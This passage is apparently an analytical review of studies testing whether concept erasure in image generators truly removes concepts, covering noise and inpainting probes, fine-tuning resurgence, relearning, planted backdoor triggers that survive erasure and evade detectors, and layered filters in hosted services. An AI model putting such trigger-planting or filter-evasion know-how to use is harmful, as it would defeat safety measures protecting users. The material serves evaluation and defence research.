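The added-noise probe is attractive because it uses the concept's name as the prompt and requires no picture or fitted vector from the tester. Models erased with RECE or either variant of ESD generated the concept more often under this probe than under the adversarial prompts.

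However, Lu and colleagues gave each model many chances to produce the concept. They generated 24 images for each prompt with different amounts of noise, and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. Even if a model cannot generate churches, one of its 24 images will look more like a church than the others. This selection seems to account for few of the detections, since the same procedure found the concept in only 1.1% of cases for STEREO and 2.7% for gradient ascent. Neither model is a clean control, because both had lost some of their general ability to generate images.

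In the preprint's appendix, Lu and colleagues varied the sampler, the program that carries out the denoising steps. With the default, which adds no randomness after the start, the erased models almost never drew the concept. With two common settings that add some randomness, the concept appeared in 13% to 14% of images for ESD-u, 17% to 18% for UCE and about 20% to 21% for ESD-x. The extra noise of the full probe raised UCE's rate only to 21.9%.

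Much of the effect on UCE therefore came from an option that any user of a downloaded model can choose. Evaluators who report a rate for plain prompts should also report the sampler. It is unclear from the appendix whether these comparison images were also picked as the best from a larger set, so the size of the effect needs checking.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that added noise can recover an erased concept. They assume that the edited model still produces a weak signal of the concept in some unfinished pictures. Generation without added noise follows a single path that may miss all of these pictures, but adding noise at every step gives it some chance of reaching one, where the remaining signal could lead to the concept. This explains how the probe could work, but only by assuming the signal that the probe is meant to detect. The argument also proves only that the probability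 is above zero, so the concept might appear as rarely as once in a billion images.

In one reported case, adding noise brought back a church after both learned embeddings and UnlearnDiffAtk had failed. The preprint reports this for models erased with methods such as gradient ascent and STEREO, which would be striking because these models look most like cases of true removal. However, the project page for the published version links the result to UCE and the two variants of ESD instead. The case is therefore safer to treat as evidence that a strong probe can miss what a weak one finds than as evidence that removal by gradient ascent can be reversed.

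### Inpainting and the visible part of the picture

Inpainting produced by far the highest rates. A classifier found the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the erased models' finished pictures, compared with 77.7% for the base model. Taken at face value, these figures mean every method failed, even gradient ascent, whose rate was at most 6.5% in every other probe.

The mask explains much of this. A white box 225 pixels square hid the centre of each 512-pixel-square picture, covering about 19% of its area. The classifier received the whole picture, including the rest of the original image that the tester had supplied. A garbage truck with something odd in the middle of its side is still easy to recognise, so a correct label is weak evidence about the model that filled the hole.

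To interpret their result, Lu and colleagues would also need to know how often the classifier names the concept when the box contains something irrelevant. The published accuracies are compatible with a rate of either 60% or 30%. If the rate were 60%, using it as the control in the formula for the surviving share would mean that the erased models kept between 10% and 51% of the base model's contribution. If it were 30%, they would have kept between 66% and 82%.

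To avoid inflated scores, the testers also used CLIP to compare only the contents of the box with the concept's name, and this changes the results considerably. The last row below gives CLIP scores for images that the same models made from the concept's name. The classifier almost never found the concept in those images, so their scores are a rough guide to how CLIP scores an image without the concept.

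| Measure | Base | Gradient ascent | Task Vector | STEREO | ESD-u | RECE | ESD-x | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inpainting, accuracy on whole picture (%) | 77.7 | 61.7 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Inpainting, CLIP score inside the box | 29.5 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 22.7 | 23.9 | 26.3 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Concept's name as prompt, CLIP score | – | 24.3 | 23.1 | 19.6 | 20.9 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 22.4 |

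ESD-u and UCE have nearly the same accuracy, but ESD-u painted something much less like the concept inside the box. Gradient ascent's CLIP score was about the same inside the box as with the concept's name, which suggests that it painted hardly anything relevant there. RECE, ESD-x and UCE scored four to six points higher inside the box than with the name. These differences are small given that scores vary by about three points between images, and a cropped patch may not score on the same scale as a complete picture. Still, the CLIP scores roughly match the results of the other probes, while the accuracies are similar for all seven methods.

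Inpainting results are also harder to interpret when the erased concept is an artist's style. Lu and colleagues show a Task Vector model filling in a recognisable *Starry Night* after Van Gogh had been erased, even though the model resisted learned embeddings. Most of the painting was visible, and a model can continue swirling brushstrokes without any stored information about the artist. If it had reproduced specific details hidden by the box, that would be much better evidence that the weights still contained information about Van Gogh's work.

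The software is another reason to doubt the inpainting result. According to the appendix, the program used Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas the erased models were edits of version 1.4. The appendix doesn't explain how the testers combined the program with the erased models, and any unedited part could have helped fill in the missing area of the image.

These problems are specific to this experiment, not inherent to inpainting as an access path. A mask that covered the entire object, or a celebrity's entire face, would leave the model only the surrounding context to work from. Showing the judge only the filled region would keep the rest of the image from influencing the judgment. The tester could then fill the same region with a model that never learned the concept and compare the results.

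### What the most resistant methods cost

To measure retention, Lu and colleagues used each erased model to generate ten images of each of the twelve concepts they had not erased from it. They give no baseline for this test, but about 78% of the base model's images of the same concepts were recognisable in the completion test, which is a reasonable point of comparison.

| Method | Unrelated concepts recognised (%) | Approximate loss against 78% |
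|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 52.2 | 33% |
| STEREO | 52.8 | 32% |
| Task Vector | 60.4 | 23% |
| ESD-u | 70.4 | 10% |
| ESD-x | 71.3 | 9% |
| RECE | 71.7 | 8% |
| UCE | 75.0 | 4% |

The three methods that best resisted learned embeddings also did the most damage to other concepts. When the testers erased Van Gogh, gradient ascent and STEREO interfered more than the other methods with pictures of churches and with Picasso's style. Churches are clearly unrelated to Van Gogh, though Picasso is arguably a related concept because both men were painters.

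How much gradient ascent damages the model depends partly on when the developer stops training. Lu and colleagues trained for 10 steps to erase English springers and garbage trucks, and for 60 steps for each other concept, because longer training is known to ruin the model. Other stopping points would have given different combinations of resistance and damage, so comparing two methods at one setting each can't show which offers the better trade-off overall.

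However, methods that resist one attack about equally well can differ in how much they damage other concepts. Erased concepts appeared at almost the same rate with Task Vector and STEREO under learned embeddings, but Task Vector kept 7.6 percentage points more of the other concepts recognisable. STEREO resisted adversarial prompts, added noise and classifier guidance better. A developer choosing between them would need to know which of these a user could attempt.

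*M-ErasureBench* has no comparable retention figures for its three erasure methods, so it does not show whether Receler, which resisted black-box embeddings, also made the model worse at drawing other concepts. Amara and colleagues found that their Receler model drew lookalike objects less reliably than the unedited model did.

### Judging avoidance against destruction

UCE is the clearest case of avoidance. The concepts it erased returned under learned embeddings, completion and classifier guidance, while the model's other abilities stayed almost intact. The black-box test with inverted noise is closest to the definition of avoidance, because its empty prompt bypasses whatever the edit did to the concept's name. In that test, UCE redrew the erased class from the unedited model's noise as reliably as one could expect the unedited model to. ESD-x behaved much like UCE in the probes that Lu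 and colleagues ran, which makes sense for an edit confined to the cross-attention layers.

Gradient ascent is the method most likely to have destroyed the concept, but the evidence for this is less direct. Low rates on every path other than inpainting could mean that the model had lost the concept, or only that the edit had made it worse at generating images in general.

Lu and colleagues also looked for the difference by tracking the model's output as the edit became stronger. At each stage they prompted for the concept, generated 25 images, and used CLIP to measure how far the average image had moved from the original. They expected a model that had lost the concept to settle on one neighbouring concept, and a model that merely avoided it to produce a mixture.

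The images broadly matched the predictions. With gradient ascent and Task Vector, the average moved away steadily and often reached a consistent replacement. With both variants of ESD, it moved abruptly at first and then levelled off, and the images were more varied.

The shape of these curves may partly reflect how the methods train. ESD trains toward a fixed target, so its output should stop changing once it reaches that target, whereas gradient ascent has no target and keeps changing the model for as long as training continues. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent replacement is also an unreliable sign, because an avoidance method such as UCE can produce one too.

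Task Vector fits neither description well. It moved steadily during the edit and resisted learned embeddings, which both suggest destruction, but classifier guidance recovered the concept in 30.2% of cases. The classifier may have added some of the concept itself, but it could have done the same with gradient ascent, where the rate was 3.7%. The results for STEREO are similarly mixed.

The team concludes on its project page that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The results support this for four of the seven methods tested (UCE, RECE and the two variants of ESD). They don't show that any of the other three destroyed a concept. To show that, a model would have to fail to generate churches on every path while still drawing other buildings about as well as before, and no method in either study came close to doing both.

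## Tests that change the model: later fine-tuning and planted triggers

All the probes so far leave the erased model's weights unchanged. But people who download a model often fine-tune it, training it a little further on their own pictures to teach it an art style or a product, usually without any thought of the erased concept. Someone may also have planted a trigger in the model before the developer erased anything. Evaluators test later training to see how long an erasure lasts, and planted triggers to see whether an erasure method also removes a route to the concept that it wasn't set up to target.

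### Training on unrelated pictures

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) tested whether harmless training can bring back an erased concept, which they call concept resurgence. They applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD, UCE, MACE, SDD, EraseDiff, SalUn and Scissorhands. SDD and EraseDiff retrain the model in much the same way as ESD. SalUn and Scissorhands first identify the weights that matter most to the concept, then retrain those.

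In the celebrity test, they erased 100 people, fine-tuned the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities, and then prompted it for the erased people by name. In the object test, they erased automobiles, ships and birds, and fine-tuned on a few pictures of things like trout, bees and roses. None of the fine-tuning pictures showed an erased concept, and the team did not choose them to bring one back. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the erased concept, averaged over three runs.

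| Method | Celebrities, before training | Celebrities, after | Objects, before training | Objects, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 19.2 | 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0.0 | 35.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.2 | 99.5 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 | 89.3 | 39.9 | 99.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 83.1 | 91.3 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

With EraseDiff, objects that had seemed perfectly erased returned almost completely after further training. Some other rows are weaker evidence of a return than they seem. SalUn had barely erased the objects, and its results varied enormously between runs. SDD still drew more than half the erased celebrities before any further training. The paper's text reports a modest return for MACE on every task, but the MACE model drew the erased objects slightly less often after further training than before.

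These results are unusually good evidence that the concept was still in the weights. The tester supplies no information about the actor except his name, and a model that had never seen him would not learn his face from pictures of ten other people. A negative control would therefore score close to zero.

After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 training steps were enough to bring some of them back, compared with the 1,000 steps used in the main tests. For ESD, the return grew sharply as the number of erased concepts increased, but the other six methods did not show this pattern. Results on Stable Diffusion 2.1 were similar for the methods tested on it. ESD's celebrity rate rose from 29.1% to 92.9%, and UCE's stayed below 1%.

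The team also erased the film character Iron Man. After further training on pictures of other characters, the EraseDiff model generated him in 36.7% of images, the MACE model in 26.7%, models from four other methods in 10% to 13%, and the UCE model in none. These figures come from only five prompts, so a difference of a few points means little. Another test covered what the paper calls unsafe content, which included hate, self-harm, violence and harassment but not nudity.

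The fine-tuned model sometimes drew an erased object when the prompt asked for a different one, such as an automobile instead of an airplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues consider this more worrying because the user didn't ask for the erased object. It was rare, occurring in fewer than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method and never for three of them. For ESD the rate was 0.02%, less than one image per run on average, which a few detector errors could explain.

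### Why UCE held and ESD did not

Light fine-tuning with LoRA did not bring back the celebrities erased by UCE, so the team tried a harder test and trained all of the model's weights. It still did not generate them. The team conjectures that UCE is more stable than MACE because it maps the celebrity's name directly to a broader concept, such as "a person", whereas MACE works on the surrounding words and then adds gradient training.

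UCE's stability does not mean that it removed more, since it was among the easiest methods to defeat in the learned-embedding tests by Lu and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues. Both results make sense if UCE firmly disconnects the concept's name but leaves the concept in place. Fine-tuning on pictures of other people does not train the model to reconnect that name, and the evaluators prompted only by name. They could have checked this explanation by fitting a learned embedding to the model before and after fine-tuning.

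To explain why concepts return at all, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler model in which the noise prediction is just a matrix multiplied by the unfinished picture. They treat the erased concept as a set of directions in which this matrix has been set to zero, and derive a lower bound on how strongly fine-tuning pushes the matrix in those directions:

push in the erased directions ≥ 2 · √n · √γ

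Here n is the share of noise in the unfinished picture, and γ measures the overlap between the erased directions and those in which the fine-tuning pictures push the model. A second bound implies that a small push can still cause a large change in directions where the training pictures hardly vary. They conclude that some of the erased concept inevitably returns whenever the two sets of directions overlap.

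The bound is too weak to support that conclusion. γ is the smallest overlap across all the fine-tuning directions, so if even one direction is unrelated to the concept, γ is zero and the formula guarantees nothing. The equations also give a push in the erased directions when the overlap is zero, because the added noise points in every direction. In that case the simple model only learns to treat anything in those directions as noise, which would not bring back anyone's face. The experiments are convincing without this theory, but why the old concept returns is still an open question.

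### Training on related pictures first

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, also found that erased concepts revive after fine-tuning, even with general or unrelated prompts. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), which proposes a defence, describes how they tested this. They trained each erased model on one group of data after another, starting with concepts close in meaning to the erased one and moving outwards. The "revival point" is the earliest saved version of the model in which the concept reappears. The concept eventually returned with every erasure method they examined.

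Because the ordered test trains on the closest concepts first, the revival point depends on the content of the training as well as the amount. A cat that returns while the model is training on tigers and dogs is less surprising than one that returns after training on teapots, and the model may have partly learned it anew. Random ordering, as in the celebrity test above, is closer to what an unsuspecting user would do. The ordered version is better for finding how little training it takes to undo an erasure.

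George and colleagues tentatively explain why methods that map the erased concept onto another one are unstable. UCE is one of these methods, so its stability in the celebrity test may not extend to every kind of training data.

### Relearning from pictures of the concept

Someone who wants the concept back can train the erased model on pictures of it. Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, did this with only a few pictures and about 15 minutes of training, which adjusted only a small LoRA module. They measured the result with a knowledge recovery score:

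recovery = (rate after relearning − rate before) / (base model's rate − rate before)

A score of 100% means the concept appears as often as it did before erasure. The last column of the table gives the model's FID (lower is better) after nudity was erased and before relearning. The unedited model's FID was 17.0.

| Method | Nudity (%) | Parachute (%) | Church (%) | Garbage truck (%) | FID after erasing nudity |
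|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 60.2 | 80.9 | 72.1 | 49.0 | 18.1 |
| SPM | 57.8 | 64.9 | 75.0 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| SalUn | 7.9 | 84.8 | 62.2 | 51.0 | 33.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18.4 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 8.0 | 19.2 |
| EraseDiff | 7.0 | 52.1 | 51.1 | 17.0 | 233 |
| Scissorhands | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 129 |

Polowczyk and colleagues sort these results into short-term forgetting, where the concept comes back quickly, and long-term forgetting, where it is hard to bring back. The same method can produce either, depending on the concept. With SalUn, little of the nudity came back but most of the parachutes did, so a score for one concept is a poor guide to another.

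EraseDiff and Scissorhands resisted the return of nudity partly because the edits had badly damaged the models. An FID above 100 means the pictures hardly resemble photographs, and a model in that state has trouble drawing anything. Relearning also repaired some of EraseDiff's general damage, lowering its FID to 59.

AdvUnlearn both resisted relearning and kept its picture quality. Polowczyk and colleagues argue that it replaced the original knowledge. That is hard to accept, because AdvUnlearn edits the text encoder and leaves the U-Net, which draws the picture, unchanged. Their LoRA module adjusts the U-Net, so a likelier reason for the low score is that the training did not change the text encoder.

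Combining relearning with a prompt search also recovered far more than relearning alone. The prompt search UnlearnDiffAtk produced nudity with 21.8% of prompts on the AdvUnlearn model before relearning and 62.0% afterwards. For SalUn, the rate rose from 18.3% to 54.9%. A low recovery score under plain prompts therefore does not show that a prompt search would fail to recover the concept.

The team repeated the nudity test on Flux after erasing with ESD. The erasure was weak to start with, leaving the detection rate at 54% of the unedited model's, and the rate then rose to 94%. Most of the increase was in armpits, which NudeNet detected 43 times, up from 15. Its count of breasts, genitals and buttocks rose from 20 to 31, compared with 35 for the unedited model.

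### When relearning counts against a method

Hobbyists often teach Stable Diffusion a face it has never seen by fine-tuning it on a few photographs of a friend. So if an erased model can generate an actor's face after 15 minutes of training on pictures of him, that isn't evidence that the model had retained it. The result counts against the erasure method only if the erased model needs less training to learn the concept than a model that never had it.

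Hermann Ebbinghaus, who founded the experimental study of memory, measured his own forgetting this way in the 1880s, by checking how much faster he relearned a list he could no longer recite. The same measure works for image generators:

saving = 1 − (cost for the erased model / cost for a model that never learned the concept)

The effort needed to relearn a concept can be measured as the number of pictures, training steps or hours it takes to reach a fixed success rate. In an invented example, the erased model generates a recognisable picture of an actor after 100 steps. If a model never trained on him needs 1,000 steps, the erased model needed 90% fewer, and most of the base model's information about him was still there. If that model needs 120 steps, the erased model needed only 17% fewer, and nearly all of the likeness came from the new pictures.

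The recovery score above has no such comparison. ESD's score of 60% shows how completely the concept returned relative to the base model, but not how much of that return came from the new pictures. The score can also make a small change look large when an edit has hardly worked. Forget-Me-Not scored 41.5% on nudity, but the erased model was already at 88% of the base model's rate, so the recovery amounts to five percentage points.

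Polowczyk and colleagues checked where the recovered images came from. They took models from which nudity had been erased, retrained them only on pictures of nude men, and then prompted them for nude women. In the ESD model's 100 images of women, NudeNet detected 39 exposed female breasts before retraining and 158 afterward, the same number as in the unedited model's images. Retraining only on pictures of nude women had a similar effect on images of men.

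The new pictures can't have supplied anatomy they didn't show, so this part of the return must have come from the weights. The check is still not a full control. It separates recall from new learning for only one concept and two methods, and it doesn't measure how much nudity a model that had never drawn nudes would produce after the same training. One could build a similar check for celebrities by training on photographs of an actor as an old man and asking judges whether the model can draw him young.

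### Triggers planted before the erasure

Braun and colleagues studied tampering done before the erasure. In their scenario, someone publishes a generator that seems normal, but a certain harmless-looking input makes it draw a particular person, object or nude. A well-meaning third party later downloads the model, erases the concept and releases the result as safe. If the trigger still works, the person who planted it, or anyone else who learns it, can type it to get the concept back.

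The tamperer has to guess which concept someone will erase, but this is not difficult with nudity or a very famous face. The tampering must also leave the model working normally, or nobody would adopt it.

The researchers compared four depths of tampering, which require different kinds of access:

- the training data, for someone who can only publish misleading pictures and captions online and wait for a developer to train on them
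- the text encoder, for someone with access to that part alone
- the cross-attention layers
- the whole U-Net, which the paper calls the deep variant

The last two require access to the full model. For the training-data variant, the researchers trained the model themselves with tampered pairs mixed in, so their result shows the effect of the pairs but not how easily an outsider could get enough of them into the data.

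They also compared five types of trigger, but only for celebrities, at the three depths that alter weights, and before any erasure. On average, an invented person's name produced the target celebrity in 86.5% of images, a symbol in 85.7%, a random string of letters in 85.3%, a number in 83.3% and an invisible character in 60.5%. The invisible character's average was low mainly because it produced the celebrity in only 16.2% of images when planted in the cross-attention layers. The researchers attribute this to the character's close association with an empty prompt, which the model uses at every step of generation.

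Braun and colleagues used only the random string in their main tests because its results were steady and hardly anyone would type it by accident. A tester is just as unlikely to find it by chance, since eight random letters allow more than 200 billion combinations. How well the other four types of trigger survive erasure has not been measured.

Random strings also vary in how well they work as triggers. When the team planted three of them for the same celebrity, their success rates after a UCE edit ranged from 42% to 58%. When the team planted five strings for five different celebrities at once, two hardly worked even before erasure. Results from one random string are therefore only a rough guide to other random strings, and an even rougher guide to invented names or symbols.

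### What survived six erasure methods

The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six erasure methods, including three that look for adversarial inputs (RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn). The table shows how often the trigger produced the erased concept after erasure. The first percentage in each cell is for celebrities, averaged over ten people, and the second is for objects, using the ten classes from *M-ErasureBench*.

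| Erasure method | Training data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Whole U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 37.8 / 83.8 | 0.0 / 9.8 | 68.9 / 92.0 | 82.5 / 94.2 |
| ESD | 20.8 / 47.7 | 0.0 / 8.5 | 15.6 / 38.0 | 55.0 / 70.8 |
| MACE | 43.7 / 64.5 | under 10 / 13.0 | 0.0 / 74.4 | 49.2 / 73.5 |
| RECE | 80.2 / 92.7 | 0.2 / 12.1 | 0.0 / 6.3 | 79.7 / 94.4 |
| Receler | 36.3 / 39.1 | 0.1 / 11.9 | 0.1 / 11.7 | 19.0 / 34.9 |
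| AdvUnlearn | 0.3 / 28.4 | 44.1 / 82.8 | 7.7 / 44.1 | 57.1 / 61.6 |

With the deepest tampering, the trigger worked in 57% of celebrity images and 72% of object images on average. The control is built into the design. On erased models that nobody had tampered with, the same string produced the celebrity in none of the images and the object in 10%, which is the chance floor of a classifier with ten classes. (That floor makes the object figures look somewhat better for the tamperer than the celebrity figures.)

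An ordinary test, which prompts with the concept's name, would have missed nearly all of this. After RECE erased a celebrity from a deeply tampered model, prompts with the person's name produced their likeness in 8.8% of images, while prompts with the trigger did so in 79.7%. Tampering through the training data, which needs no access to the model, worked equally well against RECE.

Receler was the hardest method to bypass, but it also damaged the model's other abilities. Even without tampering, the Receler model generated other celebrities correctly only 67.4% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the unedited model and 91.4% for UCE. AdvUnlearn preserved that ability, at 91.7%, but the deep trigger still produced the erased concept in more than half the images.

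To test explicit content, Braun and colleagues erased nudity and ran the 931 I2P prompts labelled "sexual". They added the trigger to the front of each prompt because these prompts describe scenes and have no single name that the trigger could replace. The table shows how many exposed body parts NudeNet detected.

| Erasure method | No tampering | Training data | Text encoder | Cross-attention | Whole U-Net |
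|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83 | 262 | 137 | 484 | 897 |
| ESD | 197 | 126 | 218 | 765 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 54 | 107 | 43 | 315 |
| RECE | 52 | 333 | 92 | 52 | 819 |
| Receler | 34 | 156 | 7 | 29 | 131 |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 | 63 | 38 | 38 |
| Average | 72 | 156 | 104 | 235 | 503 |

The deepest tampering raised the average count from 72 to 503, and RECE's count rose almost sixteenfold. AdvUnlearn had the lowest count, 38, although the same tampering bypassed it in most celebrity and object images. Several weaker forms of tampering lowered the count. For example, tampering with the training data reduced ESD's count from 197 to 126. The researchers call this surprising and do not explain it.

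These counts are harder to interpret than the celebrity rates. The prompts already ask for sexual content, so the trigger only has to undo the suppression, whereas in the celebrity test it has to produce a particular face without that help from the prompt. The table also gives no count for the unedited model, so it doesn't show what share of the original nudity came back.

How much of the trigger survives also depends on when the developer stops the erasure. Braun and colleagues saved versions of the model during each erasure and tested them on three celebrities. With Receler, the deep trigger still succeeded about half the time after the name had stopped working. Further training weakened the trigger, but by then the model drew fewer than 80% of the other celebrities correctly. A developer who stops when the name fails, as would be natural, leaves more of the trigger in place than the main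 table suggests.

### Why the place of the tampering matters

Tampering with the text encoder worked well only against AdvUnlearn, the one method of the six that edits the text encoder. Tampering with the cross-attention layers worked best against UCE, which edits those layers. Braun and colleagues note this pattern, which may be due to how the models turn a prompt into an image.

A prompt passes through the text encoder, then the U-Net's cross-attention layers, then the rest of the U-Net. Suppose a tampered text encoder gives the trigger the same embedding as an actor's name. If the developer then edits the U-Net so that this embedding no longer produces the actor, the trigger stops working too, because the U-Net receives the same embedding for both. AdvUnlearn instead changes the embedding that the text encoder gives the name. The U-Net can still draw the actor from the old embedding, and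 the trigger may still produce that embedding.

The same reasoning applies one stage later. UCE changes the cross-attention output for its target words, which don't include the trigger. If the tampering has already connected the trigger to the concept in the cross-attention layers, UCE's edit does not target that connection. In general, a trigger survives if it connects to the concept at a later point in the model than the one the erasure blocks. Tampering with the whole U-Net can create a connection beyond almost any such point, which would explain why this kind of tampering was the most persistent.

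RECE seems to be an exception to the pattern. It edits the same layers as UCE, yet it removed the cross-attention trigger almost completely for all three kinds of concept. It could do this because its search for adversarial inputs looks for other embeddings that lead to the concept through those layers, and the trigger's embedding is one of them. The search didn't help against deep tampering, which doesn't depend on those layers alone.

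Some results still don't fit. A cross-attention trigger acts after the text encoder, so it should easily survive AdvUnlearn, but it worked in only 7.7% of celebrity images, compared with 44.1% of object images. With MACE the gap was wider, at 0.0% for celebrities and 74.4% for objects. The erasures used different retention lists for the two categories, which may contribute to the gap.

A surviving trigger is strong evidence that the erased model can still draw the concept. It is weaker evidence about models that nobody has tampered with, because planting a trigger adds a connection that an ordinary model lacks. Braun and colleagues suggest that developers plant triggers themselves to test an erasure method before relying on it. Unlike in the searches described earlier, the developer already knows the trigger, so a failure to bring the concept back can't be due to a search that stopped too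 soon.

### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Flux

The researchers repeated the celebrity test on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with only three of the erasure methods, because they couldn't get the other three to work there. The deep trigger produced the celebrity in 86.8% of images with UCE, 71.3% with ESD and 91.2% with RECE, somewhat more than on version 1.4. Text-encoder triggers again vanished almost entirely.

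On Flux they tested only nudity, only ESD and UCE, and only the three kinds of tampering that alter weights. NudeNet's counts on the same 931 prompts were:

| Erasure method | No tampering | Text encoder | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 275 | 287 | 377 | 761 |
| UCE | 245 | 252 | 354 | 702 |

On Flux, the three kinds of tampering rank in the same order as their averages on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the deep variant far ahead. The deep variant multiplied the nudity count by about 2.8 on Flux, compared with 4.2 for ESD and 10.8 for UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The erasures had removed less nudity from Flux, so its counts started higher and had less room to multiply, and the smaller increase does not mean Flux is safer. Braun and colleagues describe the Flux experiment as preliminary. It included no celebrities or objects, so whether those triggers would also persist on Flux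 is untested.

### Detecting a tampered model

A developer who has downloaded a model of uncertain origin could check it for tampering before or after the erasure. Braun and colleagues tried two tools for this. One of them, WeightWatcher, analyses the statistics of a network's weights. With it, they found clear deviations in the cross-attention variant compared with a clean copy of the model. The text-encoder and deep variants were much harder to detect because their changes are gradual and spread out.

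This check requires a clean copy, which exists for the official Stable Diffusion release but often not for a model that a stranger has trained further. Innocent fine-tuning also changes the weights, so a difference from the official release justifies investigation but does not prove tampering.

T2IShield monitors the model's internal activity while it generates an image. On deeply tampered models with an erased celebrity, it separated prompts with the trigger from clean ones with an AUC of about 90%. This means it gives a random prompt with the trigger a higher suspicion score than a random clean one about nine times out of ten.

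A monitor this accurate would still raise mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. It might catch 80% of the trigger prompts while flagging 15% of the clean ones. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, that means nearly 1,900 false alarms for each real one. The monitor can also detect a trigger only when someone uses it, so it can't show in advance that a model has no planted trigger. And anyone who runs the model on their own computer can run it without the monitor.

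Tampering sometimes made the concept's own name harder to erase, so a developer who finds that a normally reliable method fails on one model has reason to ask where that model came from. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the name still produced the celebrity in 56% of images after an ESD edit if the text encoder had been tampered with, compared with 13% if it had not. With three triggers planted for one person, RECE left the name working 44% of the time, up from 0.1%. But many of the most successful triggers could not be detected this way. After a UCE edit on a deeply tampered model, the name produced the celebrity in 2% of images and the trigger in 82%.

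## Tests of public image generators and the legal limits on testers

When someone requests an image from ChatGPT or Grok, the request must pass a series of checks to reach the image model, and the user sees only what passes the final check. Most of the experiments described so far ran erased models without such checks. Hosted generators give testers some of the lowest levels of access, and testing one measures the model and its filters together.

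OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A classifier first blocks requests that break the rules. A second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's content policies, then checks the text and any uploaded pictures, and checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

Such a service may refuse a request even if its model can draw the concept. If an explicit picture reaches the user, every check has let it through, but the tester can't tell which one should have stopped it. The company can also fix that failure by blocking one phrasing, without changing what the model can draw. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find* describes a possible example. The researchers believe that OpenAI tried to block their prompt after they reported it, but that the block was easy to get round. OpenAI took further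 action after the BBC contacted it.

### What each layer caught

OpenAI has access to the internals of its own service, so it can measure the layers separately. For Images 2.0, its testers wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that broke any of its policies, including those on violence and sexual content. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. The testers then checked whether each layer would have caught the pictures the grader marked as violations. The first three rows below come from OpenAI, and the rest are calculated from its figures by subtraction.

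| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violations | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image layer | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt layer | 60 | 49 |

OpenAI's headline figure is that 99.1% of attempts in instant mode ended safely. In 78% of attempts the model drew nothing forbidden, and the filters caught 96% of the violations it drew in the rest. The rate at which violations reach the user is a simple product:

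rate shown = share of attempts in which the model draws a violation × share of violations that both layers miss

For instant mode this is 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.9%. For thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request first, it is 6.7% × 12.5%, or about 0.8%. The two modes are almost equally safe for the user. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture, so it produces far fewer violating images than instant mode, but the filters miss a larger share of them. An outside tester would see nearly the same failure rate in both modes and could not discover this difference.

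The two filters also seem to make largely separate mistakes. If their misses were independent, about 20 violations would get past both filters in instant mode and 56 in thinking mode, close to the actual 27 and 58. That is why two imperfect filters do so well together on a fixed list of prompts. Their combined performance on such a list gives less assurance against someone who keeps rewording a request until both filters miss it.

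The grader is also a detector with unknown error rates. If it misses the same kinds of pictures as the safety model, those pictures count as safe and the result looks better than it is. The test in thinking mode was also less varied than its 6,944 attempts suggest, because OpenAI reran the same prompts to collect enough violations.

### Results for sexual content and real people

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* divides these results by policy, which the Images 2.0 card doesn't do. It gives them for two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and for Images 2.0 as a baseline. The table shows the outcomes for sexual content, the category that includes real people, and the whole test.

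| Category | Model | Safe picture (%) | Blocked (%) | Violation shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Sexual | Flare | 14.5 | 84.5 | 1.04 |
| Sexual | Images 2.0 | 10.4 | 87.6 | 2.07 |
| Other, including real people | Sunburst | 74.5 | 23.9 | 1.64 |
| Other, including real people | Flare | 77.9 | 20.6 | 1.53 |
| Other, including real people | Images 2.0 | 72.3 | 25.6 | 2.08 |
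| All | Sunburst | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| All | Flare | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |
| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |

OpenAI reports that none of the differences in violations shown is statistically significant, although Sunburst's failure rate for sexual content appears to be a quarter of that of Images 2.0. The percentages fit a set of 193 sexual prompts in which one picture got through with Sunburst, two with Flare and four with Images 2.0. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%.

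For sexual content, the service depends almost entirely on blocking. It blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts with Sunburst, compared with 16.3% of the prompts about violence. This card doesn't separate the prompt layer from the image layer, so it can't show how often the model would have generated the forbidden image. The low failure rate is therefore very weak evidence about whether the model has lost the concept of nudity.

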